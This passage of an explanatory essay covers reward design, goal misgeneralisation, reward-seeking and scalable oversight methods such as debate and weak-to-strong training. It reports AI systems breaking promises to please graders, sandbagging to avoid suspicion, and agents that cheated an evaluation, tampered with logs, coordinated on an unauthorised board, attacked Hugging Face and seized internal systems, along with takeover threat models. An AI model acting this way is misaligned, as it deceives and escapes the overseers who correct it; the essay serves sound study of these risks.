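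In a companion piece, *Reward Function Design: a starter pack*, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world. Almost every reward in the research literature is behaviorist, including grounded ones. He contrasts them with human social instincts, which in his account respond partly to a person's thoughts. People can feel proud of doing something admirable when nobody is watching, just by imagining how a friend would react. An artificial version of these instincts would need a reward that depends partly on the agent's thoughts. Byrnes has hypotheses about how the brain does this but says they need much more work.

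He also considers stopping the learning early. An agent that keeps adjusting its desires to fit the reward will eventually fit the reward's mistakes too, so developers might freeze its desires before that happens. This would reduce reward hacking, but the agent would face new situations with desires it had formed from limited experience and could no longer correct.

In a technical response, a commenter on the starter pack proposed a reward based on risk aversion, the preference for a safe, modest gain over a gamble. According to the commenter, the formula is simple enough for designers to prove that it ranks policies in the same order as the utility they intended. Such a proof would address one source of reward hacking, but designers would still have to decide what utility to intend, which is most of the difficulty for aims such as health or a fair divorce settlement.

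Even with a perfect reward, developers would have to rely on training to turn that reward into the agent's aim. In another exchange about the starter pack, Byrnes distinguishes designing a reward from designing an agent's motivation. He argues that if developers could write down exactly what they wanted an agent to care about, they could put that motivation directly into the part of the program that makes plans, and they train with rewards because they can't do this.

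## What a system trained by reward comes to pursue

If two versions of the health assistant give the same advice in every training case, they earn the same reward even if their aims differ, so training favours neither. The fifth premise is that a system can therefore come to pursue something its designers did not intend, even if the reward is sound.

### Three aims that earn the same reward

Suppose the developers train the assistant by having it advise inactive office workers. Its reward is how far each user can run in twelve minutes after three months of advice. Training could produce an assistant that aims to make people fitter, one that aims to make them exercise more, or one that aims for a high score, whatever the score measures.

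| Situation | Aims at fitness | Aims at more exercise | Aims at a high score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office worker, running test (as in training) | Exercise more | Exercise more | Exercise more |
| Runner with a stress fracture, running test | Rest | Exercise more | Rest |
| Office worker, but users now report their own fitness on a form | Exercise more | Exercise more | Fill in the form generously |

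Developers who watched only the office workers could not tell the three apart. Aiming at exercise is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an aim that fits the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. Aiming at the score is reward-seeking, in which a system chooses actions because it expects whatever grades it to score them highly.

Real systems have made the first kind of mistake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

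Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, traces goal misgeneralisation to the value function, the agent's learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring. An agent that plans ahead relies on this estimate because it has to choose a plan before any reward arrives. The estimate is accurate in familiar situations but can be wrong in the unfamiliar ones that an inventive plan leads to. The reward usually corrects the estimate afterwards, but the correction comes too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward.

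His clearest example is that many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their brains would register the drug as rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own reward to match what they now value. This is admirable in a person, but an AI that did the same would alarm a programmer who had written its reward and was relying on that reward.

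Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, which is a behaviour and can be just a habit. A coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped may not represent a grader internally. A reward-seeker acts on its representation of the grader, so its behaviour changes when that representation changes. It may pursue approval for its own sake, or to prevent training from removing some other aim.

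Developers could correct the assistant's fixation on exercise by adding examples of injured runners to its training, since telling them to run would lower its reward. This would not correct an assistant that aims at the score, because it already gives the right advice whenever the score is accurate.

### Which aim training favours

If several aims earn the same reward, the reward alone doesn't determine which one a system comes to pursue. According to Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that training selects, but the result also depends on how likely each pattern was to begin with.

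Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put the first influence into a formula. They call any measurable property of a model's answers a trait, such as agreeing with the user. For a trait that anyone can read off the answer, the change in its average level over one training step is

change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population.

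Suppose half of a model's answers agree with what the user suggested. Of those, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. One training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.1 and of every wrong answer by 0.9. The share of answers that agree with the user becomes

0.5 × (0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.51

The reward depended only on correctness, but agreement rose by a percentage point because it was correlated with correctness, an effect Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking.

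Researchers trained a small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, to answer arithmetic questions. Each question came with four options and a hint, such as that another person had suggested D, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. The researchers varied how often the hints were right during training, then gave the model wrong ones. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint.

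Following the hints was reasonable in training, since a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. A model that was better at arithmetic would have gained less from them. But the experiment shows that it takes little to teach a model an aim that the reward did not include. The formula closely tracked this change during training.

Hitchhiking can only amplify a trait that some answers already show, so the starting model matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this with "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the dispositions a model has before reinforcement learning affect which ones training strengthens.

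The variety of the training matters too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a way to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* had proposed the same hypothesis using a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

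Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates on one type of task. Training could reinforce a habit specific to that task up to 1,000 times. If the developers spread the same updates evenly over 100 types of task, training could reinforce each specific habit at most 10 times, but it could still reinforce the general strategy of working out what the grader wants up to 1,000 times.

This is awkward for developers because varied training is also the standard remedy for goal misgeneralisation. But trying to do what the developers want is also a general strategy, and the same 1,000 updates could reinforce it, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over the intended aim. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when the grader makes mistakes that a system can exploit, or when it was more likely from the start. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations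 that would score equally well, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, set in an imaginary world where OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They didn't simply state the preferences in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved them or realised it was being tested.

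An earlier version of the method described only one authority at a time, and it failed. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. Setting two authorities against each other removes this ambiguity. For a stylistic feature such as single quotes, the researchers measured

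gap = R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't)

where R is how often the model uses the feature. If it uses single quotes 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that cared only about users would have a negative gap.

The researchers checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified which authority each copy had been trained to please. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned towards the grader before this training.

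They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average lean towards the grader grew from the earliest snapshot to the latest. The results changed much less between snapshots when the documents set users, leadership and EU law against one another, so the later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to authority.

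The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could not finish its task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

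| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made the model keep its word, even though, according to the same documents, the leadership wanted the opposite. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

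These snapshots show what reinforcement learning can do to a model without safety training, not how a released product behaves. The trend was also weaker in two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and all the snapshots came from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its training may have been too light to produce the effect, or OpenAI's run may have been unusual.

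However, other companies' models show signs of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on whether they are easy to cheat in. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

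### How cheating and decency spread

Training a model to cheat on tests seems to make it favour graders more in general. Højmark and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

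The effects can go beyond coding style. Højmark and colleagues cite studies including a 2025 one by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. They argue that a grader that rewards cheating pushes the model directly away from what its developers intend, and that the model then learns to treat the grader's approval and the real task as separate.

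Developers can partly prevent this with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the cheat is allowed. Cheating then no longer goes against the model's instructions, so training reinforces disobedience less. The method can still lead to unwanted behaviour in new situations.

Good behaviour can also spread. OpenAI built a set of realistic conversations that test honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure, and added a small amount of this material to a model's reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which included tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results outside health.

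This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not inevitably make models worse. It is weaker evidence about their aims, because a model could also improve on these benchmarks by learning that graders reward honesty. The late o3 snapshot was honest 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked hard to find out how a test was grading them. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, and had meant to keep each agent isolated. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

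OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) says that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing answer keys.

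That motive fits reward-seeking better than goal misgeneralisation. An agent that had learned to pursue hacking for its own sake would have had no special reason to focus on the scorer. But the agents' task was to break into systems, so they were already looking for weaknesses to exploit. The 700 attackers are also far from 700 independent cases, because they read one another's messages and built on one another's work.

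The agents' own words are imperfect evidence of their motives. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts investigators examined were spoofed. No one has publicly shown that training caused the behaviour, either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

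### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks training is to blame for the incident, which he discussed in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) summarises his argument that giving models a high reward for good results encourages them to cheat and then to hide it. In his account, the agents found that cheating was the quickest way to finish their tasks and realised that evaluators would penalise them for it, so they set out to learn how the evaluation worked. Within a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's own systems and were giving themselves high marks.

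Christiano asked what the same failure would look like with the AI systems of 2028. More capable systems might see people as the main obstacle to a high score, and would then prefer them to be distracted or misinformed. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. It lacked two of the main steps, because the agents neither treated people as obstacles nor aimed to take over completely.

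He thinks there is a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years. He said any number would be subjective, but that the odds would be roughly even if AI were developed as fast and as easily as possible. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that Gizmodo contrasted this with his September estimates of a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. Gizmodo also observed that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, but thought it would be cynical to consider only that.

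A 15% chance of catastrophe would still justify a great deal of caution, so the more important objection concerns the two missing steps. An agent that wants a high score on a test this week would gain little from controlling a government. Christiano would reply that people who can detect cheating always stand between such an agent and its score, and that removing them becomes attractive once the agent is able to. As with Cohen's camera argument, much depends on how far ahead the agent cares about its reward. The incident shows that agents will do considerable harm for a score, but it lasted days and involved one evaluation, so it doesn't show that they pursue scores over years.

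In October he had told reporters that the incident and others like it caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He argued that powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks might do irreversible harm. Van der Weij's framework makes a similar prediction about varied training, so experiments could test at least part of the warning.

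### Whether decent behaviour comes from human data

All these systems began as language models trained on human text, before any reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks this makes them safer than the agents Silver and Sutton want to build. His argument has five steps.

1. Observing people teaches an agent facts and gives it no new desires. If it sees Ahmed queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing gets ice cream, and will queue only if it already wants some.
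2. Most people do pick up desires this way, because the brain's innate reward makes fitting in and caring about others feel good in itself. Byrnes puts the share of such people at over 95%.
3. Language models acquire human behaviour by another route. When a model learns that people write a certain word in a certain context, it becomes more likely to write that word itself, with no need to want anything.
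4. An agent that learns mainly by reinforcement has neither the innate drives nor this automatic imitation. It will copy people only when copying serves an aim it already has.
5. Unless its designers build social drives into the reward, such an agent will therefore be kind only while kindness pays.

One reply is that agents could learn decency from living among people, much as citizens learn honesty in societies that punish fraud. Byrnes answers that an agent with an incentive to cooperate in 95% of situations will learn to cooperate in those, but has no reason to cooperate in the other 5%. He compares this to teaching psychopaths about empathy, which he thinks makes them better at faking empathy.

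*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the reply a mathematical form. It treats the copies of an agent as a lineage, which grows when people reward what the copies do and shrinks when they don't. All the copies face the same situation at once. Suppose people reward finishing a task in 80% of generations and holding back in the other 20%. A lineage that always finishes the task dies out the first time people want it to hold back. If each copy finishes the task with probability f, the lineage's long-run growth depends on

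0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

which is highest when f is 0.8. Selection thus produces agents that balance the two actions just as people reward them. But if people were fooled into rewarding a lie one time in ten, the fastest-growing lineage would lie one time in ten.

The result also depends on whom the agents compete with. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models played a game in which a group had to contribute enough to reach a shared target. Selection within a single group favoured the model that contributed least, because it finished ahead of the others in its group. At a risk level of 0.9, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for randomly chosen groups. In larger populations, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model whose copies cooperated as well as possible with one another. The study selected among existing models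 instead of training new ones, but it suggests that interaction can reward freeloading as easily as cooperation.

Designers might instead build social drives into the reward. Byrnes aims to do this through his unfinished work on human social instincts, and he is sure such a reward would look very different from the ones Silver and Sutton propose.

Language models trained heavily by reinforcement are the best available test of how long dispositions learned from human text last. Byrnes wrote in April 2025 that language models got their abilities overwhelmingly from text, and that he saw a small but growing amount of callous behaviour as reinforcement learning increased. The o3 snapshots fit that pattern, since the later one kept its promise mainly when it predicted that the grader would care.

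There is also evidence on the other side. Olmo 3 went through reinforcement learning without becoming a measurable reward-seeker, and OpenAI's extra training strengthened good behaviour. During the Hugging Face incident, at least one agent decided not to take part and called another agent's actions malicious, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation*. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that, because a language model starts by imitating people, optimists would expect it to keep human-like goals as reinforcement learning makes it a better planner.

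Human text records decency as well as lying and cheating, so a system that starts from it has some honest behaviour for training to strengthen. This matters because, in the Price equation, selection can act only on variation that already exists. Ineffable Intelligence's superlearner, which would not start from human text, would have to get its honesty from somewhere else. AlphaZero, the best-known system to learn without human examples, can't show whether that is possible, because moves in Go don't treat anyone well or badly.

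## Whether weaker judges can supervise stronger systems

The sixth premise is that neither help for human judges nor later correction reliably closes the gap between what people want and what a system pursues. The help for judges is called scalable oversight, and it covers methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system accurately. Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate are three of the main proposals, all from 2018. They use AI systems to break a hard judgement into pieces that a person can manage. A later approach, weak-to-strong generalisation, assumes the judge will make mistakes and relies on the stronger system to work out what the judge meant.

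### Copying a team of assistants

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method called iterated amplification. Suppose an economist wants to know whether a pension reform will leave people better off in forty years. She splits the question into smaller ones, such as how many people will be over 67 and how fast wages will grow, puts each to a separate copy of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. The assistant then learns to give her combined answer directly. In the next round she works with copies of the improved assistant, so her combined answers improve and the assistant has better answers to learn from.

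At the start the assistant answers at random, so it can learn only from the answers she works out without its help. The range of questions it can answer then grows by one layer of subquestions at a time. If she asks five subquestions for every question, the tenth layer contains about ten million small questions, far more than she could answer herself.

AlphaZero improves in the same way, with tree search as the teacher:

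| | AlphaZero | Iterated amplification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick answer | The network's preferred move | The assistant's direct answer |
| Slower, better answer | A search that uses the network many times | A person who uses many copies of the assistant |
| Training | The network copies the search | The assistant copies the person and her team |
| What counts as success | The rules of the game | The person's choice of subquestions and how she combines the answers |

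Amplification has no game result to correct its errors. If the economist never asks about migration, the assistant learns to ignore migration too, and each later round builds on the omission. But amplification can aim at things that nobody knows how to score, because the economist applies her values when she weighs the answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. This problem is easy to split into two questions, where 32 shuffles take the item and where 32 more take it from there. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment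 does not show whether people could split a question about pensions.

A month later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues applied the idea to rewards in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In recursive reward modelling, people first use their own feedback to train simple agents, then use those agents to help them judge a more capable agent's work. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take a person far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The person uses this help to rate the novel, and the ratings train the writing agent.

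The method assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues point out that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but they expect it to hold again if the agent also has to explain its answer. They also warn that an agent may do anything with an aspect of the work that nobody assesses. If no helper compares the plot with existing books, the writer can copy one without penalty. They leave open whether small mistakes by the helpers grow into larger ones at higher levels. The person does a smaller share of the judging with each added level, so she is less likely to notice if they do.

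### Debate, step by step

In amplification and recursive reward modelling, the person depends on helpers that have no particular reason to look for one another's mistakes. Debate gives them one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game between two AI systems:

1. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
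3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

Developers would train the systems by self-play. Once training is over, a system can simply answer the question, with no debate.

In one example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but she can assess both. Each debater picks the reply that most damages the other's case rather than listing every advantage of both places, so the debate follows a single line through a very large number of possible arguments.

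A novice Go player can't evaluate AlphaGo's 37th move, but she can watch two strong programs finish the game from there and count the score. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero's self-play as a debate in which the rules of Go are the judge.

The argument in "AI safety via debate" depends entirely on an explicit assumption, not proved in general, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth, since a false statement gives the opponent something to attack.

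### What the 2018 theorem proves

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple algorithm that runs in polynomial time to find out how much a limited judge could settle. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If that power is 2, a question twice as long takes about four times as many steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve when its memory, but not its time, is limited in the same way. It includes finding perfect play in games of limited length, and computer scientists believe that it contains many problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

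A judge working alone can settle only problems that it could solve itself. If one AI system proposes an answer x, the judge can also settle problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. When a second system may object, the first must find a statement that survives every objection. With many rounds, the first debater, Alice, can win if

there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂ … the judge says yes

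where the x's are her statements and the y's are the replies of her opponent, Bob. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer.

Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a long calculation by checking one step. Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, but there are only six. The judge doesn't know this, so she asks Alice to split her count between the two halves of the range. The two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then has to split that count as well.

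| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's claim | How Alice splits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime and 16 is not |

The judge now has to check only whether 15 is prime. It equals 3 × 5, so it is not prime and Bob wins. She has checked four small sums and one number. With a range up to a billion, she would have to check about 30 sums and still only one number. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

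The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy for what people might achieve. They worry that human judges may believe whatever they want to hear, in which case the side telling the truth could lose when the judge decides.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two programs that could see the whole image then argued for different digits and took turns choosing which pixels the judge saw. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the dishonest one did not have to commit to a digit in advance. Neither program could lie about a pixel, so the judge always had reliable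 facts, which judges of a pension forecast would not.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob could expose Alice because he knew which half of her count was wrong. But in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that when people debated physics problems in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, though neither knew where. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

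They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits. Quick tests prove that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to call it prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without narrowing down the factors, which is far beyond any known method. If the debate halves the range 20 times and the honest debater can only guess, the chance of picking the false claim every time is about one in a million.

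The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long and can also fail if one step is wrong. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, she sees a complicated argument in which almost every step she checks is correct. In Barnes and Christiano's general strategy, a dishonest debater chooses a plausible subclaim that is about 50% likely to be true if the debater's answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected many false ones to build on.

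Self-taught systems are especially prone to this problem. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from seeing many examples, and debate checks only the first kind. AlphaZero's network judges a position immediately, using patterns learned from millions of games. In chess, it can support that judgement by playing on. A health assistant that predicts relapses equally well from patterns might have no argument that a doctor could follow, and might be no better than the doctor at finding the flaw in a false argument.

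*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the correct side can earn a higher reward, even with limited computing power, if the debaters write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. But writing everything out loses most of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### Betting on the weak points

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to keep the saving. The paper first appeared in June 2025, and a July 2026 revision corrected an error in its main theorem. In this method, one debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low.

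Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that one of these figures is too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true, and loses 0.9 in the tenth. On average it gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so hiding the flaw earns nothing. If all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows it, the same bet gains 0.1 every time. The full method repeats this over several rounds, with larger stakes in later rounds and a human judgement at the end.

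Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can protect itself against any dishonest prover by using only moderately more computing than the prover does. An honest prover can win if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability number ρ if a doubt of ε about each subclaim can create a doubt of at most ρ × ε about the conclusion.

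Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because a 1% doubt about each can amount to a 10% doubt about the whole. The method rejects unstable arguments even if they are true. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but the method could reject much of what a superhuman system correctly believes.

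The method saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each step. But the proof's bound on the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims. With 20 per step, the bound includes a factor of 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion. Because this is a worst-case bound, a trained network might need far less computation, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

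In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models with one to eight billion parameters to play the two roles, prover and estimator. The models debated questions about long passages, and stronger models checked the final claims. The estimators did not learn to give reliable probabilities. In a sample debate, the estimator put nearly every subclaim close to 50%, although it had access to the passage. The provers barely changed during training and often offered subclaims that had little to do with the question. Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the method, and the models were probably too weak to test it properly. The result does show that ordinary training can fail to find a good strategy even when one exists.

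Two further problems would remain with stronger models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists systematic human error among the open problems for debate, since debaters could steer towards questions that people reliably get wrong. Another is exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best answers during training so that training cannot reinforce them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore calls for developers to provide evidence that a model is not passing up substantial reward. If it is, even a well-designed reward might not change how the model really behaves.

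### Whether learning is the harder problem

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues objected to how researchers had framed the question. The 2018 theorem concerns the hardest cases of the hardest problems in a class, and they doubt that any physical computer, however intelligent, will solve those. When an AI system seems to solve such problems, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. On this view, an AI system's advantage over people lies mainly in what it has learned about the world, so theories of oversight should centre on learning.

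The earlier theorems also show that a winning strategy exists without showing how debaters would find it. In the prime-counting example, both debaters knew how the judge would decide, but real debaters have to learn from a judge's verdicts what convinces her, and they never see the true answers. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate, but can never learn if they oppose each other. Debaters who cooperate can present the arguments that make the judge's verdict most informative instead of trying to win.

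Their result about errors is more worrying in practice. For any number d greater than 1, they describe problems that cooperating debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs k times, the number of mistakes rises at least in proportion to d × k. With d at 10 and 5 judge errors, that is on the order of 50 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where all but k of the answers the learner sees are true, mistakes grow roughly one for one with k.

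Lechner and colleagues criticise worst-case reasoning, but their own results rely on specially built examples. They prove that debate can fail in these ways, but not how often it would. Their objection also doesn't remove the obfuscated-arguments problem, which appeared when people debated ordinary physics. If anything, it adds to the difficulty, because knowledge that a system has learned from experience is the hardest kind to check through debate.

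### Training a strong model on a weak one's answers

Weak-to-strong generalisation begins from the hope that a strong system already understands the task, so that a poor supervisor only has to indicate what it wants. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave the ceiling. Their measure is

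performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a score of 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also get 60% and score 0.

The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the two models were close in ability and almost nothing when the supervisor was very weak. Students did worst at predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, the task closest to real alignment work, usually recovering about 10% of the gap.

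Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language questions by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, they improved results by training a series of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before. Neither method worked on every task.

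### Why copied errors are the central risk

Training pushes the student to match the supervisor's labels, including the mistaken ones. Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy against the correct answers often rose at first, as it learned the task, then fell as it learned to copy the supervisor's errors. The fall began before the student had gone through the training examples once.

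The kind of mistake matters, as it does with human ratings, because a student can learn a consistent prejudice but can't predict random slips. If doctors always reject a health assistant's advice to eat more fat, for example, the assistant can learn that rule and predict exactly what they will approve. Burns and colleagues found signs of this in their experiments, where students did better when the supervisor's mistakes were harder to imitate.

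Their larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than the smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But they warn that the test may be too easy. Little in GPT-4's training would have taught it how a small model goes wrong, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes. GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of human text that contained good answers to similar tasks, so the weak labels only had to bring out what it had already learned. This would not help with knowledge that a system discovers for itself, because no human text contains it.

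Developers also couldn't calculate the share recovered for a superhuman system. The formula includes the ceiling, which can't be measured without correct answers, and developers would be using weak supervision because they lacked those answers. Supervisors could rate a student that had learned their prejudices as highly as one that had learned the task.

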